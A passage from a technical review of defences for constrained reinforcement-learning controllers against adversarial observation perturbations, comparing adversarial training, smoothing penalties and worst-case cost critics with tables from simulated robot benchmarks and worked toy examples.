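| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 78.8 | 33.3 | 6.62 |
| Ant-Run | 65.6 | 54.5 | 2.21 | 120.7 | 81.0 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 38.6 | 70.9 | 1.44 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 1.66 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 12.9 | 0.88 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 2.44 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.4 | 35.7 | 1.9 | 80.6 | 54.5 | 3.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost at least eightfold in all twelve comparisons, and brought it within the limit in eleven. The MR-trained drone in Drone-Run exceeded the limit, with a cost of 6.62. Its reward without attack also varied widely across the five training runs (mean 226, standard deviation 74), so some of those runs probably went badly.

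A policy can stay within the cost limit on average and still exceed it in some episodes. The MC-trained drone in Drone-Run has a mean cost of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 6.5. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread this wide means many episodes had little or no cost while a few went far over 5. Ant-Circle shows the same pattern, with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 5.3. Violations are close to absent only in Car-Run.

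In this task, the MC-trained policy seems to have learned to keep a safety margin much more than to ignore false readings. The MC attack speeds up the undefended car and raises its reward by 11%. It still speeds up the MC-trained car almost as much, raising its reward by 9%, from 506 to 553, but that car starts far enough below the speed limit to stay under it. The vehicle on a line also learns a safety margin when it moves its target from 0.8 to 0.75.

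Xu and colleagues later trained ADV-PPOL(MC) themselves. These are their average costs under the MC attacker:

| Task | Undefended | Noise-trained | MC-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 76.4 | 65.3 | 8.58 |
| Ball-Run | 10.6 | 141.4 | 4.58 |
| Car-Circle | 25.6 | 40.7 | 2.74 |
| Car-Run | 282 | 58.6 | 0.44 |

The MC-trained policy has the lowest cost in every row, so the main result holds in a second team's implementation. Its cost exceeds a limit of 5 on Ball-Circle and narrowly meets it on Ball-Run. The Ball-Circle cost has a standard deviation of 39, which again suggests a few episodes with very high cost.

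None of these figures covers attacks that were absent from training, and the released ADV-PPOL policies performed much worse against the recording-based attack of Fan and colleagues.

### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Training on random perturbations takes far less compute because it needs no critics or search. It also protects against the kind of noise used in training. When Liu and colleagues tested noise-trained policies under random perturbations, the average safety cost was between 1.0 and 3.7 in five tasks and 7.3 in Drone-Circle. Undefended policies had costs of 14 to 30 in four of the six tasks.

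Against the MC and MR attackers, noise-trained policies exceed the cost limit in eleven of twelve cases. In Car-Run, the cost is about 184 with or without noise training.

The vehicle on a line suggests why. Suppose its correction strength is 1, the radius is 0.25 and the cost limit is 5 in an episode of 200 steps. Under random noise, the vehicle's next position is its target g plus a random shift between −0.25 and 0.25. With g = 0.7625, it crosses the boundary in 2.5% of steps, or five times per episode, which is exactly the limit. Training on noise therefore doesn't push the target any lower. But an MC attacker applies the worst shift at every step, so the vehicle settles at 1.0125 and commits a violation on nearly all 200 steps. A target of 0.75 would have prevented these violations. Random noise seldom produces the worst perturbation and almost never repeats it, so a policy can meet the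 limit in training and still be unsafe against an attacker who repeats it deliberately.

The Car-Run rewards fit this account. Under the MC attack, the noise-trained car earned 584, only 4% more than the undefended car earns on true observations, so it was probably just over the speed limit for most of the episode. The undefended car exceeded the limit by more and earned 625, but the cost is all-or-nothing, so the extra speed did not add to it.

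The one noise-trained success, a cost of 0.04 for Drone-Run under MC, is misleading because the same policy had a cost of 33 under MR. Harmful observations therefore existed within the ball, but the MC search missed them. The MC attack also reduced the policy's reward from 343 to 265, so it evidently slowed the drone down.

### The same training with FOCOPS

In principle, any constrained algorithm that learns from fresh experience can train on attacked episodes. Liu and colleagues tested this with FOCOPS in the two Car tasks. The table gives the average cost per episode.

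| Task | Training | No attack | MC attack | MR attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | Undefended | 0.0 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| Car-Circle | Against MC | 0.0 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Car-Circle | Against MR | 0.0 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Car-Run | Undefended | 0.0 | 27.0 | 25.1 |
| Car-Run | Against MC | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Car-Run | Against MR | 0.0 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Under attack, the defended policies have costs below 2 in all eight cases, so the benefit does not depend on the details of PPO-Lagrangian. However, the test is easy, because Liu and colleagues did not repeat it on the harder drone and ant tasks.

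### What the training costs

ADV-PPOL adds two critics, their slow copies and a search at every time step of every episode. Liu and colleagues' settings imply the following number of searches per training run:

| Task | Rounds | Time steps per round | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 100 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Car-Circle | 100 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Drone-Run | 250 | 80,000 | 20 million |
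| Ant-Run | 250 | 80,000 | 20 million |
| Drone-Circle | 500 | 60,000 | 30 million |
| Ant-Circle | 800 | 80,000 | 64 million |

Training took from 4 hours for Car-Run to 7 days for Ant-Circle, on four processor cores per policy. At 10 milliseconds each, the upper end of the reported time, the searches alone would take 11 hours for Car-Run and more than 7 days for Ant-Circle if run one after another, so the real searches must have been faster or have run in parallel. Liu and colleagues give no separate times for undefended training, so the attack's share of the total is unknown. Their networks are small, with two hidden layers of 128 or 256 units. Each search would take much more computation for a policy that reads camera images.

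They acknowledge that attacking the policy while it collects data could be too expensive outside simulation, and that training might become unstable in complex problems with many state variables. On a physical robot, the training attacker would also cause real safety violations by design.

### Reusing old experience

PPO and FOCOPS discard each batch of experience after using it, which is one reason they need millions of steps. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO, reuse old experience. Liu and colleagues left training these two against an attacker to future work.

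For ordinary reinforcement learning, Nakanishi and colleagues have since found a way to train against an attacker that needs no episodes of its own. The strongest earlier methods alternate between training the policy and training a second learner to attack it. The attacker needs its own episodes against a fixed policy, which doubles the number of steps, and its data go out of date as soon as the policy changes. (ADV-PPOL avoids the doubling because its attacker uses search and does not learn from episodes.) Nakanishi and colleagues observe that when an attacker minimizes reward, the value it assigns to each situation is the negative of the policy's value, so the policy's own critic can guide the attack.

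They call the method VALT, for virtual alternative training. In one version, a small network generates false observations with probability

ν(s̃|s) ∝ p(s̃|s) · exp(−V(s, s̃)/α).

Here p is uniform over the ε-ball, and V(s, s̃) is the predicted value of acting on s̃ when the true state is s. The attacker is most likely to choose observations that lead to poor outcomes, and a smaller α concentrates the attack on the worst of them. The critic that computes V predicts values under an attack that continues in later steps, unlike the critics in ADV-PPOL.

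The next table compares this version with PPO-based alternating training on four standard simulated robots. Each score is the lowest average reward under any of eight attacks, so higher is better.

| Robot | Steps, alternating | Steps, VALT | Worst score, alternating | Worst score, VALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 1 million | 3,504 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 10 million | 0.5 million | 1,806 | 2,986 |
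| Walker2d | 10 million | 1.5 million | 2,359 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 20 million | 3 million | 2,408 | 2,757 |

VALT scores at least as well using one twentieth to one seventh of the steps. But simpler smoothing methods had higher worst scores than VALT in Walker2d (5,180) and Ant (3,196), although the one in Ant needed 10 million steps.

All of these scores measure reward. Nakanishi and colleagues discuss the MC and MR attackers but leave them out of their comparisons because their attacker aims to reduce reward and their problem has no cost limit. Their central observation also does not apply unchanged to constrained policies. A constrained policy maximizes reward minus a penalty on cost, while an MC attacker maximizes cost alone, so the attacker's values are no longer the policy's values with the sign reversed. An off-policy version of ADV-PPOL would have to evaluate reward under an attacker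 that ignores reward, and keep λ matched to the current cost under attack while learning mostly from old episodes.

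## Does smoothing the policy or its critics prevent violations?

Smoothing takes less computation than ADV-PPOL, which has to search for a harmful observation at every time step of every training episode. The policy trains on true observations, with a penalty that discourages it from changing its actions much when an observation changes only slightly. The penalty is meant to limit how much an attacker can alter the policy's actions through small changes to its observations, but this has mostly failed for constrained policies. When Liu and colleagues tested the standard smoothing penalty, it reduced the violations that random noise causes in all six tasks, but under the maximum-cost (MC) attacker the cost stayed above the limit in every one.

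### Two measures of smoothness

The KL divergence between two action distributions, p and q, is

D_KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a)·log(p(a) / q(a)).

It is zero when p and q are identical, and it has no upper limit.

The total variation distance between two action distributions p and q, D_TV, is half the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all actions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the probability of any set of actions differs by at most D_TV between the two distributions. Proofs tend to use D_TV, while algorithms use D_KL because it is easier to compute. Since D_TV ≤ √(D_KL/2), a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

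Lipschitz continuity limits how fast a function can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a policy this means

D_TV(π(·|s′), π(·|s)) ≤ L·‖s′ − s‖ for all states s and s′.

If a policy's Lipschitz constant is at most L, an attacker who can perturb observations by up to ε can move its action distribution by at most Lε. Roboticists often impose this constraint for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on humanoid robots used it mainly to damp oscillating movements.

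### The state-adversarial penalty

The best-known smoothing penalty comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training often made learning unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. They also proved that an attack cannot lower a policy's total reward by more than a constant times the largest D_TV between its actions on a true state and its actions on an allowed false observation. Their method, SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO), therefore penalizes that difference during training. The penalty greatly improved reward under attack in tests with three learning algorithms across ten environments.

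Liu and colleagues added the penalty to PPO-Lagrangian and called the result SA-PPOL. Each round of training has four steps.

1. The policy runs episodes on true observations.
2. For every visited state s, the maximum action difference (MAD) attacker searches the ε-ball for a false observation s̃. The search adds random noise to its steps. It needs the noise to get started, because D_KL is at its minimum when s̃ = s and the gradient there is zero.
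3. The algorithm computes D_KL(π(·|s)‖π(·|s̃)). It treats π(·|s) as a fixed target, so training changes only the response to the false observation.
4. The policy update maximizes the usual PPO-Lagrangian objective minus β times this divergence, where β is a weight that the developer chooses.

The policy never acts on the false observation s̃ during training, so there is no data on what would happen if it did. The Lagrange multiplier λ depends only on the cost of clean episodes. Once that cost is below the limit, nothing in training favors a larger safety margin, so all the protection has to come from smoothness.

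### What the cost bounds guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove two upper bounds that connect smoothness to safety cost. Besides L, ε and the discount factor γ, they use two quantities:

- C_m is the largest cost a single step can have.
- p_s is the probability of entering an unsafe state from s in the next step, under whichever action makes this most likely.

If the attacker falsifies a single observation, in state s, the expected future cost rises by at most

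2Lε·(p_s·C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ)).

The proof takes three steps:

1. The false observation changes the probabilities of actions. The absolute changes add up to 2·D_TV, which is at most 2Lε.
2. Each action leads to an expected immediate cost of at most p_s·C_m, because only unsafe states have a cost.
3. All later costs together are worth at most C_m/(1 − γ), the total if every step had the maximum cost. The factor γ discounts them by one step.

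If the attacker falsifies every observation, a policy that normally satisfies the cost limit κ has an expected cost of at most

κ + 2LεC_m·(1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²)·(max p_s + γ/(1 − γ)),

where max p_s is the largest p_s of any state. The term 1/(1 − γ) adds up the one-step effects over the episode. The term with (1 − γ)² allows for the attacked policy ending up in different states from the ones it would normally visit.

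Both bounds shrink as the policy becomes smoother or the attack weaker. Liu and colleagues call them tight because the added cost falls to zero when L or ε does. At realistic values, however, they are loose. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.995, C_m = 1 and p_s = 1, the one-step bound is 0.1 × (1 + 199) = 20, which would allow a single false observation to add four times a cost limit of 5. The episodic bound is about 163,000, which rules nothing out because total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 even if every step is a violation.

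Guaranteeing at most 5 units of extra cost at this radius would require an L of about 0.0012. The policy's action probabilities could then differ by no more than 0.00006 anywhere in the ε-ball, so its actions would barely depend on its observations.

A safety margin also barely lowers the bounds. Reducing p_s from 1 to 0 lowers the one-step bound only from 20 to 19.9, because nearly all of it comes from the worst-case estimate of later costs. Liu and colleagues point to p_s as a sign that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, which is still sensible advice.

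Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in Zhang and colleagues' reward bound to 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest single-step reward. At γ = 0.995, this raises the constant only from 79,602 to 80,000 times that reward. They also replaced the largest D_TV over all states with the average over the states the policy visits. The reasoning depends only on the size of the signal at each step, so it also applies to cost. If D_TV is at most 0.05, the resulting bound on extra cost is 4,000, which is about 40 times tighter than the bound of 163,000 but still 20 times the highest possible cost.

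### Why smoothing only delays a persistent attack

In the example of the vehicle on a line, smoothing means lowering k, the strength with which the vehicle corrects its position. The target is again 0.8 and the boundary 1, and the MC attacker always lowers the observed position by 0.25. With k = 0.2 instead of 1, the vehicle moves by

y′ = y − 0.2·(y − 0.25 − 0.8) = 0.8y + 0.21.

With k = 0.2, the attacked vehicle moves from 0.8 to 0.85, 0.89 and 0.922 in its first three steps. It reaches 0.998 on step 7 and crosses the boundary on step 8, at 1.008. With k = 1, it crossed on step 1. It still comes to rest at 1.05, because it stops only where the false position equals the target, and k doesn't affect where that is. In a 200-step episode, the vehicle with the smoother policy has 193 violations instead of 200. Its KL penalty, k²(ỹ − y)²/2σ², is 96% lower.

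Smoothing works much better against random noise, which causes a violation in 10% of steps when k = 1. With k = 0.2, successive errors largely cancel before the vehicle has moved far. Its position has a standard deviation of about 0.05 around the target, so the vehicle almost never reaches the boundary 0.2 away. It would also stay short of the boundary during a deliberate attack that lasts seven steps or fewer.

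Raising σ, which makes the vehicle's actions more random, also reduces the KL penalty, but it would not help because the attacked vehicle would still settle around 1.05 on average. Only k = 0 stops the attack altogether, and with that setting the vehicle never moves toward its target.

The delay is so short because each action shifts the vehicle's position, and small errors add up. Speed errors in Car-Run probably don't add up this way, because the policy directly sets a target wheel speed. A slightly wrong action produces a slightly wrong speed, no matter how long the attack lasts. A smoother policy should therefore speed up less under attack, and smoothing should work better in this task than in tasks where violations depend on position.

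### SA-PPOL under attack

Liu and colleagues trained SA-PPOL on the same six tasks as ADV-PPOL. Each table cell shows the undefended policy's average cost per episode, then SA-PPOL's. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | Random | MAD | MC | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 16.7 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 184.0 → 13.8 | 184.1 → 11.8 |
| Drone-Run | 20.5 → 11.1 | 48.3 → 56.9 | 79.0 → 52.4 | 78.8 → 42.8 |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 → 1.1 | 7.1 → 3.0 | 65.6 → 70.5 | 120.7 → 122.7 |
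| Car-Circle | 29.6 → 5.1 | 4.9 → 17.4 | 38.6 → 126.3 | 89.2 → 94.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 14.3 → 3.2 | 42.0 → 23.6 | 24.1 → 72.8 | 20.0 → 20.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.9 → 2.8 | 4.9 → 3.5 | 67.4 → 76.5 | 80.6 → 82.2 |

Under MC, SA-PPOL had a higher safety cost than the undefended policy in four tasks, but this doesn't show that smoothing makes policies more dangerous. In Ant-Run and Ant-Circle, the difference was small compared with the variation between episodes. In Drone-Circle and Car-Circle, the attack left the undefended policy hardly able to do its task, which can also keep the cost down. The undefended policy lost 78% of its reward in Drone-Circle and 44% in Car-Circle, compared with 43% and 32% for SA-PPOL. Under the maximum-reward (MR) attacker, SA-PPOL's cost in these four tasks was within 6% of the undefended policy's, so smoothing made practically no difference there.

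Car-Run is the clear exception. The MC attack raised the undefended car's reward by 64 and the SA-PPOL car's by 32, so it probably made the smoothed car speed up about half as much. That would explain why the smoothed car's cost was more than 90% lower than the undefended car's, though it was still nearly three times the limit.

The penalty does protect reward, which is what Zhang and colleagues designed it for. In Drone-Circle, MAD cut the undefended drone's reward by 62% and the SA-PPOL drone's by only 13%. In Car-Circle, the losses were 59% and 26%. But a policy can still leave the safe zone when its actions change very little and it keeps most of its reward. SA-PPOL exceeds the cost limit in three tasks under MAD, the attacker that supplies the penalty's false observations.

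Without an attack, SA-PPOL stays within the cost limit in every task. Its reward is within 6% of the undefended policy's in five tasks and 15% lower in Drone-Circle.

### When the penalty uses cost-aware attackers

MAD ignores cost, so a natural change is to use MC or MR to choose the false observations in the penalty, and Liu and colleagues tried both. The training episodes are still clean, and only the search for s̃ changes. The table gives each policy's reward without attack and its cost under MC.

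| Task | Undefended: reward | SA-PPOL(MC): reward | SA-PPOL(MC): cost | SA-PPOL(MR): reward | SA-PPOL(MR): cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 552 | 3.28 | 549 | 25.7 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 223 | 23.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 383 | 34.3 | 114 | 9.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 439 | 91.1 | 420 | 99.3 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 480 | 54.7 | 336 | 51.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

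In Car-Run, SA-PPOL(MC) satisfies the limit on average, with a cost of 3.28 under the MC attack and 2.73 under the MR attack, and gives up less than 2% of the undefended car's reward. The MC attack raises its reward by only 16, half as much as for standard SA-PPOL. Many episodes still exceed the limit, since the standard deviation of the cost under MC is 5.7. ADV-PPOL(MC) has almost no violations in this task.

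SA-PPOL(MR) has a cost of 25.7 in Car-Run, with a standard deviation of 51.5. These figures would result if one of the five training runs produced a car with a cost of about 129 and the other four produced cars with almost none.

In the remaining tasks, the policies either are unsafe under the MC attack or earn too little reward to be useful. The drones and ants with zero cost barely move. Liu and colleagues count a policy as failed if it earns less than 30% of the undefended policy's reward. By this standard, SA-PPOL(MC) fails in Ant-Circle, and SA-PPOL(MR) fails in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle. The failed Ant-Run policy exceeds the cost limit even without an attack, with a cost of 6.6.

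Liu and colleagues blame the direction of the penalty. Suppose an ant has not yet learned to walk and stands still in state s. The MR attacker looks for a nearby observation s̃ at which the policy takes a more rewarding action, such as a useful step. The penalty then trains the policy to stand still at s̃ too. Because the algorithm treats π(·|s) as fixed, the penalty never trains the policy to take the useful step at s. Whenever the policy finds a better action at a nearby observation, the attacker finds that observation and the penalty replaces the action with the worse one from s.

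MC can have the same effect, because high-cost actions in these tasks are often rewarding too. MAD chooses s̃ only by how much the action changes, so its penalty is not biased against good actions. This would explain why standard SA-PPOL learns normally in all six tasks.

### Smoothing the critics

Developers can also smooth the critics. The simplest method adds the size of the critic's gradient to its training loss. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, trained a critic V(s) with the loss

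½·(V(s) − R̄)² + β·‖∇V(s)‖²,

where R̄ is the future reward estimated from experience and ‖∇V(s)‖ is the sum of the absolute slopes of V in each coordinate of the state. They combined this with a search for the lowest-valued state near each next state, and trained the policy on that pessimistic value. An unregularized critic can have wildly inaccurate slopes, which would mislead the search.

The tests ran each policy in 121 versions of each simulated task, with the mass and friction of the robot's parts scaled by factors from 0.2 to 1.8. On a four-legged robot, the method with the smoothed critic earned more reward than the three competing methods when the parts were light and friction was high. The tests changed the physics but did not falsify the observations, and the tasks had no safety cost.

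*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) earlier used a penalty closer to SA-PPO's, applied to either the policy or the critic. The critic version penalizes the largest squared difference between Q(s, a) and Q(ŝ, a) over all observations ŝ near s.

Plain smoothing can make a critic too optimistic. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, studied policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Smoothing spreads the high values of well-covered states to neighboring states that never appear in the recordings, and some of these may be dangerous. Their method therefore treats errors in the two directions differently. With δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), the loss is

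(1 − τ)·δ² if δ is positive, and τ·δ² if δ is negative,

for the ŝ that makes it largest. At τ = 0.2, overestimating the value of a neighboring state by one unit costs four times as much as underestimating it by one. RORL also trains several critics and lowers the predicted value wherever they disagree, as they tend to do on unfamiliar states. Yang and colleagues attacked a policy trained with CQL, a standard method for learning from recordings, on a simulated walking robot. Its performance dropped under even tiny perturbations, and adding the smoothing loss made it considerably more robust, especially to large ones.

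All of these critics predict reward. No published experiment seems to have smoothed a critic that predicts safety cost and then attacked the policy's observations. *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (2021) has the closest title, but its "cost" is a learned score used in teaching a policy to copy an expert and is unrelated to safety violations.

The methods would need changes to suit a cost critic, because the dangerous error is underestimating cost rather than overestimating reward. RORL's weights would have to be swapped, and disagreement between critics should raise the predicted cost instead of lowering the predicted value.

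The all-or-nothing costs in Run and Circle are a harder problem. Chen and colleagues justify their penalty with earlier proofs that value functions are Lipschitz when the reward, the policy and the dynamics all are, but a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary is not Lipschitz. Suppose a critic predicts the vehicle's cost at its current position, and its slope cannot exceed 2. If it spreads the jump evenly around the boundary at 1, its prediction rises from 0 at 0.75 to 1 at 1.25. At 0.8 it predicts 0.1 instead of 0, which is a useful warning. At 1.05, where the attacked vehicle comes to rest, it predicts 0.6 although every step there is a violation. Even a perfectly trained smooth critic would predict ordinary cost, whereas the worst-case cost critic of Xu and colleagues estimates the highest cost a perturbation could cause.

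A smooth critic also does not guarantee a smooth policy. *POISE* (2026) shows why for algorithms that train the policy to pick the action with the highest predicted value. When the state changes slightly, the critic's preferred action moves by approximately

(change in the critic's slope with respect to the action) / (curvature of the critic with respect to the action).

A change of 0.1 in the critic's slope moves the preferred action by 0.01 if the curvature is 10, but by 1 if the critic is nearly flat, with a curvature of 0.1. *POISE* therefore penalizes the two factors together. In six simulated control tasks, it made the policy's actions 5.9 times smoother on average, compared with 2.2 times for the best competing method. Reward showed no clear change in four tasks, rose 14% in one and fell 11% in another. The experiments measured how much the actions oscillated and included no attacks.

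A constrained policy's preferred action depends on both the reward critic and the cost critic, through Q_r − λQ_c. Smoothing only the cost critic would therefore leave abrupt changes in the reward critic that an MR attacker could still use.

### Combining smoothing with other defenses

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the SA-PPO penalty often works best when added to another method. Researchers have combined it with other penalties and with attack-based training, such as the alternating scheme of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). To explain why it helps, Andam and colleagues derived bounds on the reward an attack can take away under two other methods, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial trains on the worst action probabilities any allowed observation could produce, and WocaR-RL favors actions with a high worst-case value. Each bound is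 the method's own training loss plus a multiple of D_TV between the normal and the attacked policy. Either method alone therefore reduces only part of its bound, and the SA-PPO penalty reduces the rest.

The tests used 2,328 attackers for each combination of method and robot. The table gives the average reward under the most damaging of three kinds of attack, so higher is better.

| Robot | SA penalty | Radial | Radial + SA | WocaR-RL | WocaR-RL + SA | SA, learned weight |
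|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,028 | 4,614 | −89 | 4,397 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 859 | 1,054 | 596 | 1,151 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 543 | 3,977 | 185 | 4,444 | 3,866 |

Adding the penalty to Radial and WocaR-RL improved both on every robot. The penalty was unreliable on its own, and the Walker2d policy trained with it alone earned a reward of 6,129 without an attack but only 7% of that under attack.

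The last column comes from a method that adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The developer sets a tolerance, which is the fraction of the normal reward that an attack may take away, and the weight rises while the estimated loss exceeds it. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ in the same way for cost, so a constrained policy could have a second multiplier for the cost that an attack adds. Andam and colleagues measured only reward and did not try this. Their method also requires the developer to choose a tolerance instead of a weight. The results in the table use a tolerance of 50% for HalfCheetah, 20% for Hopper and 10% for Walker2d. Under one of the attacks, Walker2d's reward fell from 4,858 to 1,679 when they set its tolerance to 50%.

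Liu and colleagues did not test the KL penalty together with ADV-PPOL. The nearest evidence comes from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, in which four agents on an 8×8 grid each see a small window around themselves. Its training method perturbs 30% of the observations in each batch. The SA-PPO penalty stays at zero for the first 5% of training and then grows to full strength over the next 15%, so the agents can learn the task first. A second penalty, which takes less computation, applies to random perturbations. An optional final stage adds Gaussian noise to the observations and trains the policy to keep the same preferred action by a clear margin.

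| Training | Success without attack | Average success under attack | Success in the worst of 21 attack settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Attacks and smoothing | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| With the final stage | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

Too much smoothing again stopped the policy from learning. When the final stage's smoothing term had a weight of 0.30 or more, instead of 0.05, the policy became almost deterministic within a few rounds and stopped exploring. A separate, smoother policy trained to copy the finished one had the most stable actions under noise, but its success rate without an attack fell to 57.5%.

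Success here means the share of agents that reach their goals, and there is no limit on collisions. The results also don't separate the effect of smoothing from that of the other changes, because the recipe includes choosing the final version of the policy by its success under attack, and none of the published comparisons removes the SA-PPO penalty alone.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attack. Ordinary PPO's 2.5% comes from a single-step gradient attack with a radius of 0.20. Under a ten-step search with five random restarts and the same radius, ordinary PPO reached 72.5%, compared with 79.2% with attacks and smoothing and 82.5% with the final stage. A longer search should do at least as much damage as a single step, so the ten-step search evidently missed the worst observations.

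## Can a policy be trained on worst-case cost without simulating an attacker?

Adversarial training protects a policy against the false observations that the attacker's search finds, but a gradient search can miss the worst ones. An alternative that needs no simulated attacker is to calculate every action that an allowed false observation could cause. A critic then learns the cost if the policy always took the most harmful of those actions.

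TCRL, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains constrained policies on worst-case cost without simulating an attacker. Its policies had no violations when tested with no attack, with random noise, or with the maximum action difference (MAD) attacker. But under the maximum-cost (MC) attacker, their average cost exceeded 5 in three of four tasks.

### Worst-case reward in WocaR-RL

The idea comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which estimates the lowest total reward a policy could receive under attack.

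Nakanishi and colleagues illustrate why such long-term estimates matter with an agent that has to cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is more reliable in fog. Smoothing makes the agent's steps less sensitive to fog but gives it no reason to choose the wide bridge. A worst-case value does, because the narrow bridge has a very low worst-case value despite its high normal value.

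WocaR-RL starts from the set of reachable actions, which contains every action the policy π could take in state s when an attacker chooses the observation:

Ω(s) = {π(s̃) : ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε}

The worst-case critic in WocaR-RL learns like an ordinary reward critic, except that its training target uses the worst reachable next action:

r + γ·min Q(s′, a′), with the minimum over all a′ in Ω(s′).

The same rule applies at every later step, so the critic estimates the reward under an attack that never stops, unlike the critics behind the MC attacker. WocaR-RL can learn this estimate from ordinary episodes because it uses the attack only to calculate the target.

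The policy then trains on a weighted combination of the usual advantage and the worst-case value. WocaR-RL also adds the smoothing penalty from SA-PPO and weights it more heavily in states where a bad action would lose the most reward.

Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-RL on four simulated robots. Of the five attackers they tried, a trained attacker called PA-AD was usually the most damaging. Under PA-AD, WocaR-RL earned 2% to 21% more reward than the best competing method, a form of alternating training. On the one-legged Hopper robot, WocaR-RL needed 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps and 5.2 hours for the competing method.

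### Bounding the policy's actions

The exact set Ω(s) is hard to compute for a neural network, so WocaR-RL and TCRL compute a box that is certain to contain it. The simplest way is interval bound propagation, which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used to train image classifiers. For each number inside the network, it tracks the midpoint μ and the radius ρ of an interval that contains the number. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, the intervals change as follows:

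new μ = Wμ + b and new ρ = |W|ρ,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. An activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on the two ends of each interval separately. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

Take the vehicle on a line with a correction strength of 1 and a target of 0.8. Its policy moves it by 0.8 − ỹ, where ỹ is the observed position. A small network with two hidden units can represent this policy for all positive ỹ:

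h₁ = ReLU(2ỹ), h₂ = ReLU(ỹ + 0.8), action = h₂ − h₁

Suppose the true position is 0.8 and the perturbation radius is 0.25.

1. The observation ỹ has midpoint 0.8 and radius 0.25, so it lies between 0.55 and 1.05.
2. The first unit has midpoint 1.6 and radius 0.5, so h₁ lies between 1.1 and 2.1. The second has midpoint 1.6 and radius 0.25, so h₂ lies between 1.35 and 1.85. ReLU changes neither, because all these numbers are positive.
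3. The action has midpoint 1.6 − 1.6 = 0 and radius 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. It therefore lies between −0.75 and 0.75.

The true range is −0.25 to 0.25. The interval is three times too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. An action of −0.75 would simultaneously require h₁ = 2.1, which happens at ỹ = 1.05, and h₂ = 1.35, which happens at ỹ = 0.55.

An interval that is too wide never misses a dangerous action, but it can make a policy too cautious. With a target of 0.75, the vehicle is safe from every attack, but a developer who relied on the intervals above would have to lower the target to 0.25.

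Training can reduce this problem. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained on their own interval bounds adapt until the bounds are tight, provided the radius starts at zero and grows slowly. The smoothing penalty in WocaR-RL also helps, since a policy that responds less to small changes has fewer reachable actions. This may partly explain why WocaR-RL did so much worse without the penalty in Andam and colleagues' tests. TCRL's training objective has no such penalty.

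The bounds hold for every perturbation of the allowed size, whereas a search can miss some. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, a search with 200 gradient steps and 10 random restarts found no perturbation of a handwritten eight that changed the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a two.

### The worst-case cost critic

TCRL replaces reward with cost and the minimum with a maximum. Its worst-case cost Bellman operator is

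(ΓQ)(s, a) = E[c(s, a) + γ·max Q(s′, a′)], with the maximum over all a′ in Ω(s′).

Xu and colleagues prove that Γ is a contraction. Its values converge to the highest expected future cost that any attacker within the ε-ball could cause. The worst-case cost of a state, V(s), is the highest Q(s, a) over the reachable actions in that state.

The constraint then applies to V instead of the ordinary expected cost:

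maximize the total reward subject to V ≤ κ.

As in PPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the cost limit, but the penalty now grows while the worst-case cost estimate is above the limit, even if the policy has no violations in its actual episodes. This pushes the policy to keep a safety margin, which SA-PPOL's penalty does not do.

If the estimate were exact, this constraint would be stronger than the one in ADV-PPOL, which covers only the attacker used in training. Every attacker in this literature picks its observations from the same ball, so a policy that satisfied V ≤ κ would keep its cost within the limit under all of them.

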